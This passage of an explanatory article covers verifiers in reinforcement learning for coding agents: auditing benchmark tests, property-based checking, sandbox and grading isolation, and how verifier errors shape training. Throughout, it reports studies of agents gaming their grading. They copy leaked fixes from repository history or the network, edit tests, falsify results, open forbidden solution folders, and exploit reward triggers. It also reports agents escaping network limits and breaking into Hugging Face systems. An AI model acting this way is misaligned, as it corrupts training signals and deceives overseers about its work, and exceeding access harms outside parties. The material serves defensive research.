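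A smaller problem would remain, since some verifiers accept one valid submission but reject another. In one of four additional sets of verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, 76 verifiers accepted no valid submission, 123 accepted all of them and 23 accepted only some. Those 23 are about one in six of the 146 that accepted at least one.

### Auditing the benchmark's own verifiers

These results depend on the labels of the hidden submissions and on the original benchmarks' verifiers, and either can be wrong. *VerifierBench* screens both with six checks:

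1. Run the original verifier on every submission and compare its verdict with the label that the submission received when someone constructed it.
2. Repeat the run from the same initial state and require the same verdict.
3. Trace every recorded verdict to the exact submission and verifier version that produced it.
4. Look for submissions that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
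5. Confirm that the submissions expose three useless verifiers, which accept everything, reject everything or accept only the reference.
6. Alter one check in the original verifier and confirm that its verdict on some submission changes.

The fifth check would expose `only_reference`, the bad duration verifier that passed all four basic checks. The sixth applies mutation testing to the verifier instead of the solution, and it covered 1,410 combinations of task and alteration.

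The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal Bench. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes, so a submission could pass a test that had never run. Another verifier was supposed to check that a web page triggered no alert, but it also passed the page when the browser failed to start. The last verifier passed the same submission in some runs and failed it in others. The other eight removed tasks were five function-calling tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules on default arguments, and three SWE-bench tasks with faults in reading test reports.

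When a label and a verdict disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements. If the label and verdict both rest on the same misreading of the instruction, they agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Why an author's own tests miss the problem

The models could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but those solutions usually met any mistaken requirement in the verifier, so the test didn't expose it. In one Django task, GPT-6-astra's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to protect the tests from tampering. The model's own correct example passed because it edited a different file. All four hidden correct patches edited an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`, so the verifier rejected them.

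More examples in the permitted files would not have exposed the mistake. Wrong patches would not have exposed it either, because the verifier correctly rejects a wrong patch in a forbidden file, even though it does so because of the file's location and not the faulty code. With a different agent framework, the same model wrote a verifier that protected the test files specifically and ran the patched code. That verifier accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the broad ban was not needed to reject those wrong patches.

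Qwen3.7 Plus made a similar mistake with function calls. The tool's documentation said that the type of DNA mutation was optional and defaulted to "insertion". The model's verifier treated a missing value as an empty string, and every correct example the model tried included the value. The verifier rejected four of nine valid submissions because they relied on the default.

In other cases, the model submitted a verifier that had never accepted a correct example. One verifier had to recognize an order containing three office items, but its list of office words omitted headphones, so it found only two items and rejected all nine valid submissions. *VerifierBench* traces 16 faulty verifiers to such unjustified checks. In eight, the model had tested only solutions that the check allowed. In the other eight, no correct example had passed. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures,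 so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

### Checking properties instead of comparing answers

One way to avoid favoring the reference is not to compare submissions with it, as in the Sudoku environment by Zeng and colleagues. A program that checks the puzzle's rules can be short (0 marks an empty cell):

```python
def valid(grid, puzzle):
    boxes = [[grid[r + i][c + j] for i in range(3) for j in range(3)]
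             for r in (0, 3, 6) for c in (0, 3, 6)]
    groups = list(grid) + list(zip(*grid)) + boxes
    complete = all(sorted(g) == list(range(1, 10)) for g in groups)
    keeps_clues = all(p in (0, g) for given, row in zip(puzzle, grid)
                      for p, g in zip(given, row))
    return complete and keeps_clues
```

The properties have to be complete. Without `keeps_clues`, the agent could submit the same memorized grid for every puzzle.

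Zeng and colleagues also include a task to find a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. The checker only has to confirm that each point appears once and a link joins each consecutive pair. Similarly, if the task is to find a function whose derivative is $2x$, a checker that compares the answer with a stored $x^2$ would reject $x^2+7$, which is also correct. A checker that differentiates the answer would accept both.

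For software, the equivalent is to test what a user or another program can observe. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a command's help text omits one of its options. The reference fix makes the internal function `usage()` return the text, and the test inspects that return value. A patch that added the option to the printed text, as the issue asked, earned zero reward. A test that ran the help command and read its output would have accepted that patch.

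Property checks are harder to write for a large repository, where no short list of rules defines a correct patch. The developer can instead write several correct patches and check that the verifier accepts them all. Each patch should vary something the instruction leaves open, such as the file edited, the order of steps, the wording of a message, or whether an optional value appears. Patches that differ only in variable names add little to the test. Someone who hasn't seen the verifier is more likely to write a useful variant because they don't know which details it depends on.

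### Stating what the tests require

Sometimes a test is reasonable but the instruction is incomplete. The instruction for one SWE-Gym task specifies an error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The untrained model failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added the message to the instruction in one sentence, the model succeeded in seven of eight.

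*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied this remedy to a whole benchmark. It required each instruction to state every behavior that the hidden tests check, but not how the reference implements it. In one task, the instruction told the agent to use a folder's name, so agents reported "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". The repaired instruction says to remove the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks and discarded 22 because of unstated requirements like this one. Counting all defects, they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

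When engineers edited an instruction after reviewing a suspected defect, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference wrote a solution to the new version. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence that the tests accept correct alternatives than rerunning the reference, but it still covers only one correct solution.

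If a test depends on the reference's internal design, adding that design to the task description is the wrong repair. Liu and colleagues point out that this would turn a request to fix a bug into a request to reproduce one implementation, so they add only behavior that users can see and reject tasks whose tests require anything else. Sometimes a repair does have to reveal internal details. One repair by Zhang and colleagues had to name the internal function that the test calls, which also told the agent where the fix belonged. Of their 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded.

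In the duration task, the developer should add `split_units` to the instruction only if other code needs it. Otherwise, removing the import and testing only `to_seconds` keeps the task the same and lets any correct rewrite pass.

### Trading one error for the other

Making a verifier stricter often reduces false positives but increases false negatives. When Qwen3.7 Plus wrote its verifiers in the Codex agent framework instead of the benchmark's standard one, they rejected 92.1% of invalid submissions, up from 82.6%, but accepted 34.0% of valid ones, down from 57.6%.

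Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight, but their effect on the rewards depends on how often the policy succeeds. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol have nearly the same score, 53.4 and 52.9. Over all hidden submissions, Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 68.3% of valid and 13.7% of invalid ones, and GPT-5.6-sol's accepted 56.6% and 1.3%. For 1,000 rollouts on hard tasks, of which 100 are correct, these rates would give:

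| Verifiers written by | Correct rollouts rewarded | Wrong rollouts rewarded | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 68 | 123 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57 | 12 | 83% |

If half of the rollouts were correct, the shares would be 83% and 98%. Strictness matters most when the policy usually fails, because there are more wrong rollouts that could pass. The calculation assumes that the policy's mistakes resemble those in the benchmark. It also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread across tasks. Many of the wrongly rejected rollouts would belong to tasks whose verifier accepts nothing.

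When the only choice is where to set a threshold, such as the numerical tolerance for accelerator kernels, rejecting fewer valid solutions means accepting more invalid ones. A check that tests the right thing can reduce both errors. In one *VerifierBench* task, the agent had to update the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email unchanged. GPT-5.6-sol's verifier could not parse the profile format and rejected all 24 submissions, including six valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8's verifier accepted all six valid submissions, but it also accepted 12 of the 18 invalid ones because it didn't properly check the name and email. Kimi K3's verifier parsed the format and checked those fields, and it accepted all six valid submissions and only two invalid ones.

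A developer can tell these cases apart only by running both correct and wrong submissions after every change. For example, Ray's strict mathematics checker rejected all 60 wrong answers, but a checker that rejects every answer would do the same.

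## Resisting shortcuts: leaked answers and interference with grading

A verifier can accept every correct solution, reject every wrong one and still reward an agent that did not do the task. Suppose the maintainers of the duration code later fixed `to_seconds`, and the agent's copy of the repository contains their fix. An agent that finds and copies it submits a correct function, which will pass any fair set of tests. Another agent might leave the function broken and change the recorded result from 0 to 1, in which case even sound tests no longer determine the reward.

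Rewarding copied repairs trains the agent to copy more often, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose a quarter of the rollouts copy the repair and always pass, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each copying rollout has an advantage of +1.22, while honest attempts average −0.41. This difference is larger on harder tasks, where honest attempts pass less often.

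### Three kinds of shortcut

An agent may find the answer from inside its environment, for instance in the repository's later history or over the network. It may also change what the verifier grades or how it grades, by editing the tests, replacing a tool they rely on or falsifying their report. Or it may fit its work to the tests it can see. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, calls the first of these solution leakage and the second verifier exploitation.

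| Shortcut | Example in the duration task | Is the function correct? | Would more tests help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the answer | Copying the maintainers' later repair | Yes | No |
| Altering the grading | Changing the recorded result | Usually not | No |
| Fitting visible tests | Storing the three expected answers | No | Yes, if the agent can't see them |

*LEGO-RL* found all three behaviors. Before it added defenses, agents read the repository's history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, edited test files at 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the reference fix at 1.9%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader itself applied the reference patch, so the reward did not depend on the agent.

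### Removing the answer from the environment

Most software tasks come from a fix that a public project has already made. The task developer copies the repository and resets it to the commit before the fix. This changes the visible files, but later commits can remain in the copy's history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that two public training collections, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, kept the full history, including the fix. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch.

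The leak also inflates test scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares the public environments of SWE-bench Pro with copies that have the same files but no later history. Removing that history lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%, that of GPT-5.4 by 3.3 points, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.7 points. When two Qwen models were instructed to inspect the history, the leak raised their pass rates by 17 and 21 points.

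To close this path, the developer has to delete both the later commits and every name and log entry that leads to them. *One to More, More to One* describes keeping the tags on earlier commits, because some projects need them to determine their version number when they build. The answer can also survive outside the history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered it from build output and a second source directory, so its developers removed both, along with installed copies of the project.

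Agents with network access can also download the answers. *Avalon-M1* describes an audit of OpenSWE tasks in which agents downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, even though the developers had already removed later history from the tasks. The developers then restricted network access by host, path and request type, and tightened the rules after setup but before the agent's first command.

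Cutting off the network stops many shortcuts from succeeding, but it doesn't stop agents from trying them. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, after removing later history. The table gives percentages of rollouts with and then without network access:

| Model | Tried a shortcut | Succeeded with one | Passed the tests |
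|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7 → 58.7 | 43.8 → 25.2 | 80.6 → 71.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 23.9 | 87.7 → 75.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 → 91.0 | 79.2 → 34.0 | 89.6 → 76.9 |

Adding an instruction to work out the solution independently reduced attempts to between 9.4% and 14.2%. These figures come from the same three models, acting as a panel of judges. People who checked a sample of the Qwen model's rollouts agreed with the panel on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successes, so the large differences are credible but the exact rates are not.

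Ludwig and colleagues also count it as a shortcut when a model recalls the fix from its training data. No change to the environment can prevent this, but a developer can write new tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the GLM and Qwen models still tried shortcuts in more than half of their rollouts but succeeded in at most 7.4%.

### Keeping the grading out of the agent's reach

*Multi-step SWE* is a benchmark in which an agent keeps extending its own code through 5 to 15 steps, each with its own verifier. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, treat all code from the agent as potentially hostile. They built it to test models, but a training verifier that runs an agent's code needs the same protections. Each of their defenses closes a particular path and leaves others open:

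| Defense | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a copy of the work in a separate container | Leftover processes and altered system tools | Hostile code within the work itself |
| Rebuild the program from source | Ready-made programs that don't match the source | Source code copied from elsewhere |
| Run the agent's code with low privileges | Changing the reward or reading expected outputs | Mistakes in the permissions |
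| Give zero reward if any tests fail to run | Passing by preventing a test from running | False results from tests that do run |
| Use altered versions of public tests | Stored answers to the public versions | Errors that the altered tests also miss |
| Allow no public network access | Downloading the answer | Recall from training data |

Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own verifiers during development, and the results show why several of these defenses are necessary. On a task to build tools for the Go programming language, a submission that could read the expected outputs passed 62 of 133 cases. On a task to speed up encryption code, a submission that stored earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times faster for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call.

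Altered tests work like the renamed trains in Helff and colleagues' experiment. The official tests for tasks based on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so the verifier also runs versions with different account balances and computation limits. A program that calculates the results passes both versions, while one that has stored the official answers fails the altered tests.

Giving zero reward when tests don't run prevents skipped tests from counting as passes, a fault that *VerifierBench* found in most Terminal Bench tasks. The rule should not apply when the infrastructure fails, but these failures are hard to distinguish from crashes caused by the agent's code.

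A separate container also doesn't protect the verdict if the grading program runs alongside the agent's code. In many software projects, the tests load the code being tested into their own process, where hostile code can falsify the results. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes applying the agent's changes in a second, fresh sandbox before grading a repository task. This removes anything the agent left running, but the submitted changes still run with the tests.

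Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with SplitBench, a system that separates running the code from judging its output. For the duration task, the test environment would receive "1h30m", run the agent's function and return a number. A trusted program outside that environment would hold the expected answer, 5400, and compare the two. Hostile code could take over the whole test environment, but a false report of success would have no effect, because the trusted program accepts only values. Each test or group of tests also gets a fresh environment, so one can't affect the next.

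Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, and the new and original graders agreed on 98.7% of the attempts compared. Of 429 attacks written during the conversion, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench's graders accepted none. The zero is weak evidence of robustness, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a task only once its grader rejected all the attacks on it.

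A separate test is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each task with full access to the grading code but not to the expected answers. Of the 168 attacks it completed, 42 passed, for these reasons:

| Reason for the pass | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 33 |
| The expected answers were already public | 5 |
| The submission produced the expected results without the required implementation | 3 |
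| The conversion contained an error | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

So isolation does not fix weaknesses in the tests. The last row also covers only what the attacker was free to try. Its instructions prohibited escaping the container or attacking the network controls, and the model's own safeguards stopped some attempts. In addition, 87 of the converted tasks still rely on the test environment's report for older features, though not for the feature the agent had to add.

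### Planting shortcuts to count them

Developers can't count shortcuts reliably if they have to recognize each one in a long transcript. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) therefore plant shortcuts in an environment and have a program record when an agent uses one. In text games with a hidden solution file or a deliberate bug, most models used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder. Forbidding the shortcuts reduced their use but did not end it.

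Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and monitored every read and write. Five models attempted each task once under each of five instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
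|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, a general warning cut the rate by roughly half, and a more specific one cut it much further. Gemini's rate rose 12 points after the general warning, but with fewer than 90 runs per cell, that difference could be due to chance. The general warning is the realistic case, because a developer who knew exactly where the leak was would remove it.

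The first column is the hardest to interpret because a note in the folder says that it holds reference solutions and tests but doesn't forbid reading them. An agent without further instructions might reasonably have opened the folder. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The later columns measure something closer to disobedience. All the rates are lower bounds on how often agents take shortcuts, because the monitor detects only access to the planted files.

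Even a low rate of shortcuts matters in training. If each rollout independently had an 11.8% chance of using the shortcut, as Kimi K3 did after the general warning, 63% of groups of eight would contain at least one shortcut. In practice, shortcuts would probably cluster on hard tasks, so fewer groups would contain one, but those groups would have few honest passes to reinforce alongside it. An instruction makes shortcuts rarer at the start of training, but the verifier still rewards those that remain.

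### Searching where there is nothing to find

Unlike the experiments with planted files, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied what models do when the answer isn't available to them. Gui chose 20 tasks that models solved only some of the time, from three large projects including the Linux operating system. The sandbox had no network connection, none of the projects' later history and no second copy of the source code. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax, attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

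Nearly all of the eight looked for an answer anyway. Gui sorts the searches by how far they went beyond normal engineering: looking for later commits, reading the repository's internal storage, and searching the rest of the computer for newer source code or hidden tests. At least one of the eight made such a search on all but two tasks. Claude was flagged on one task, a software build problem, where Gui considers it normal to inspect installed packages.

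According to Gui, the models typically tried to solve the task first and began searching when they got stuck. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. The difference may arise because agents could come across the planted folder while looking around.

The experiment shows that agents still search when the environment is sealed, but it doesn't reliably measure how often. Gui's tables list which kinds of search occurred in any of three runs, not how many runs contained them, and some flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, can be ordinary work. The agents also couldn't edit the code to try out a repair, which may have made searching more likely.

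Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The audits in *Avalon-M1* show that public training collections leaked answers, and *Maco-RL* reports that models used such leaks during training. Helff and colleagues also showed, using train puzzles, that training can instill a shortcut that the verifier rewards, though no answer leaked in their experiment.

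But these results show only that leaky training could have produced the habit, not that it did in the eight models Gui tested. Gui did not examine their training data or compare them with earlier versions. Programmers routinely look through a project's history and check whether someone has already fixed a bug, so a model could pick up the same behavior from ordinary text and code.

*SWE-Master* (2026) blocked the model from retrieving the fix throughout training. When the block was lifted to test the model after supervised training (learning from examples), its success rate went from 57.8% to 57.0%. The developers identified 51 task attempts in which the model still tried to retrieve the fix. Of these, 56.8% succeeded, about the same as the rest, so searching gave the model no advantage. The model may have acquired the tendency in earlier training by others, since searching had never worked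 during the developers' own training.

A better way to test Gui's claim would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the leaks and one without. If the copy trained with leaks searched much more often on new, sealed tasks, the leaks would be the cause. Comparing Claude with the other models can't settle this, because they differ in much more than their training environments.

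### Why no list of defenses can be shown complete

To prove a list of defenses complete, a developer would have to know every way an agent's work could reach the answer or influence the verdict, whether through the operating system, the compiler, installed packages, the test software or any service the agent may contact. Attacks can reveal a missing defense, but a failed attack shows only that one path is closed. Zeng, Liu and Lin added a check after each successful attack, so their list includes checks only for attacks that someone had thought to try.

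Some paths can't be closed without making the task impossible. An agent may need a package server to install software, and access rules don't control what the agent does on that server. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations used flaws in a permitted package server to get around network restrictions. The agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks.

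Defenses can also contain mistakes. In one SplitBench task, a comment in the grading code gave the expected answer. The AI agent that wrote the conversion and the one that reviewed it both missed this. The attacking model read the comment and passed.

Developers can still make the narrower guarantee that a false report of success can't earn a reward in SplitBench if the container holds, the expected values stay outside it, and the trusted program has no bugs. Any of those conditions can fail, and none of them stops the model from using answers it remembers. Developers therefore have to keep checking rollouts after training starts, as the Qwen team does with a behavior monitor. A sudden rise in the pass rate is a good reason to read some of them.

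## Random errors, persistent errors and their effect on training

Audits, repairs and sandboxes reduce a verifier's errors but rarely remove them all. The effect of the remaining errors on training depends less on how many there are than on whether they recur. A random error occurs independently in each rollout, with a probability that depends only on whether the solution is correct. A persistent error recurs whenever the same kind of output appears, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that kind of output.

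### Random errors and the size of the signal

Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate, and let $t$ and $f$ again be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the verifier passes (its true and false positive rates). The pass-rate formula for Zhou's judge then also gives the expected reward:

$$pt+(1-p)f=f+(t-f)p$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, for example, the expected reward is $0.2+0.7p$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.2, because correct and wrong rollouts both receive it on average. Each extra percentage point of true success still adds 0.7 points of reward, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. Random errors multiply the signal by $t-f$, so training favors correct solutions as long as $t$ exceeds $f$. If the two rates are equal, the verdict carries no information, and if $f$ is larger, training favors wrong solutions.

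GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so in large groups the expected advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by $(t-f)/\sigma$. At the 37.5% success rate of the duration example, this difference is 2.07 with a perfect verifier and 1.40 with the noisy one, about a third less.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis to a whole training run. They treat the possible answers to a question as competing types whose shares grow or shrink according to their advantages. In this model, the share of wrong answers falls to zero whenever $t$ exceeds $f$, and noise only slows the fall. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers, flipping the test verdicts at random. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model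 solved about 12.8% of these problems.

| True positive rate $t$ | False positive rate $f$ | $t-f$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The observed threshold matches the model's prediction. Accuracy rose clearly when $t$ exceeded $f$, hardly changed when the two were equal, and fell almost to zero when $f$ was only 0.1 higher than $t$.

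The experiment provides less evidence about the final outcome. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and nobody has shown that they would have caught up. They might never catch up if the developer penalizes the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, a penalty that Rad and colleagues switched off. Their equations predict that training with the penalty settles at the point where the penalty balances the reward. That point depends on $t-f$, so a noisier verifier would give lower accuracy no matter how long training continued.

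### Noise that preserves comparisons within a group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random error rates of up to 50%. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and rewarded each program by the share of three tests it passed. With up to 20% noise, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached without noise. At 30%, it was two points lower. Each run's best score was on average eight points below the best score without noise at 40%, and thirty points below at 50%.

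These are averages over three to six runs per setting, scored on only 90 problems, so larger losses are possible. At 20% noise, the 95% interval extends from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better.

The kind of noise also matters. In the main experiment, a noise event inverted every test result for all 16 rollouts in a group at once. If this happens with probability $n$, a rollout with advantage $A$ keeps it with probability $1-n$ and gets $-A$ otherwise, for an average of

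$$(1-n)A-nA=(1-2n)A$$

This agrees with the general formula, because here $t=1-n$ and $f=n$. At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains, and the rollouts in each group either keep their original ranking or have it exactly reversed. When Plesner and colleagues inverted individual rollouts or individual test results instead, the errors scrambled the ranking and did more damage. At 10% noise, the best scores averaged 0.891 for whole groups, 0.864 for individual rollouts and 0.854 for individual tests, compared with 0.900 without noise. A real verifier is unlikely to invert a whole group, so the two lower scores are probably the better guide, although each comes from only two runs.

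At 50% noise the test results carried no information, yet the best score still rose from 0.487 before training to about 0.60. Plesner and colleagues had not added noise to the penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the improvement in the other runs may also have come from learning the format.

### A wrong answer that always passes

The calculation changes if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time. Suppose that 2% of a policy's answers to a question are correct, 6% are one particular wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, and 92% are wrong answers that it always rejects. Assume also that each class of answer grows in proportion to its reward above the mean. If $x_i$ is the share of class $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the mean reward, then

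$$\frac{dx_i}{ds}=x_i(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $s$ measures training time. The correct answers, with share $c$, and the accepted wrong answer, with share $w$, both have a reward of 1. They grow at the same relative rate, $1-\bar r$, so

$$\frac{d}{ds}\ln\frac{c}{w}=(1-\bar r)-(1-\bar r)=0$$

Their ratio stays at one to three while the rejected answers die out:

| Measured success | True success | False positive rate $f$ | $t-f$ |
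|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (start) | 2% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 10% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 20% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% (limit) | 25% | 100% | 0 |

A developer who measured the error rates at the start of training would find $t=1$ and $f=0.06$. If those errors were random, 94% of the signal would survive and true success would approach 100%. With the persistent error, true success stops at 25%. The false positive rate rises during training because training eliminates the wrong answers that the verifier rejects, but not the one it accepts.

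This happens through the advantages that GRPO computes within each group. If the accepted wrong answer is the only pass among eight rollouts, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. At the starting shares, this would happen in 27% of groups. About half of all groups would contain at least one pass, and in 69% of those every pass would be false.

The 25% figure depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats the question in isolation, although practice on other questions might make correct answers more common here too. It leaves out clipping, the drift penalty and random variation in sampling. It also assumes that two classes of answer with the same reward grow at the same relative rate. In Rad and colleagues' version of GRPO, the more common of two rewarded classes grows faster, so the wrong answer, which started three times as common as the correct ones,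 would displace them, and true success would end near zero. If the correct answers had started more common, they would have displaced the wrong one. In both versions, the verifier gives correct and wrong answers the same reward, so it does not steer the policy toward the correct ones.

The error also has to be fully persistent. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer with probability $a$, the logarithm of $c/w$ grows at the rate $1-a$. For any $a$ below 1, the correct answers eventually outnumber the wrong ones, though this happens slowly if $a$ is close to 1.

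### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of both kinds by building them into a verifier that was otherwise correct. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, both of which started with about 20% correct answers, for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterward:

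| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
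| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The persistent false negative had little effect because the models stopped using the formula marker. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then received a reward, and learning plateaued.

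The two trigger words led to different results because each was followed by a different kind of answer. A model that learned to start with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. When a model learned to use "python" instead, it wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. The verifier rewarded the invented number, and the model lost the ability to add.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score the model's outputs with the correct verifier and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. A negative value means that the trigger usually appears in answers that are worse than average. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

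| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase that correlated with bad answers caused training to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases that correlated with bad answers tended to fade before the policy learned to exploit them. Phrases that correlated with good answers spread along with those answers and caused training to plateau.

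The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well training will turn out. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the verifier's tolerance range so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training with it gave worse final results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to miss in one direction.

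When the trigger word "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it at all. The growth model predicts a change in this direction, since a trigger that works only part of the time has a lower expected reward than a correct answer.

Occasionally using a correct verifier also helped. When it was used at one step in ten, progress was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

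Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced these errors, and a single word that earns the reward on every task is an extreme case. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Weak tests that developers already use

Rajan's audit found wrong patches that pass existing tests but did not show what happens when a model trains on such tests. Zhang studied this on MBPP, fixing the main hypotheses and the analysis in advance. One group of models received its reward from MBPP's few original tests, and the other only from the much larger generated set that Zhang had used to audit those tests. Everything else was the same: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 250 training tasks, 400 GRPO steps and five random seeds.

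The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger test sets, they were 0.20 points worse (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74, where negative means better). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the whole interval is below that limit. The weaker original tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming the models.

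However, training on either set of tests improved the models' results by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other benchmark, HumanEval+. An accepted loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of that gain, and even 0.75 points would be a substantial part of it. The experiment therefore rules out a severe loss, but there could still have been a meaningful one.

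Zhang also found that 47.57% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger tests were actually wrong. In most of the rest, the larger tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow. These errors in the stricter verifier may have hidden part of its benefit.

False passes made up about 15% of all passes at both the start and end of training. This matches the simple growth model, in which the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones stays constant. The untrained models already produced most of the recurring wrong outputs. Among groups with at least one pass, 11.9% had only false passes, far below the 69% in the example.

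The contrast with Egashira and colleagues probably comes from how widely one trick applies. The word "python" earned a reward on every question, whereas the weak tests in MBPP accepted a different wrong program for each task, so a policy that learned one of them gained nothing on the next task. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs differed.

Zhang also trained two smaller models from other families for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again the share of groups with only false passes did not grow during training. For one of these models, however, there were too few runs to detect a moderate rise. On held-out tasks with weak tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind, which suggests possible harm. This may be chance, because the difference went the other way in one of the other families.

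### Whether the verifier still ranks answers correctly

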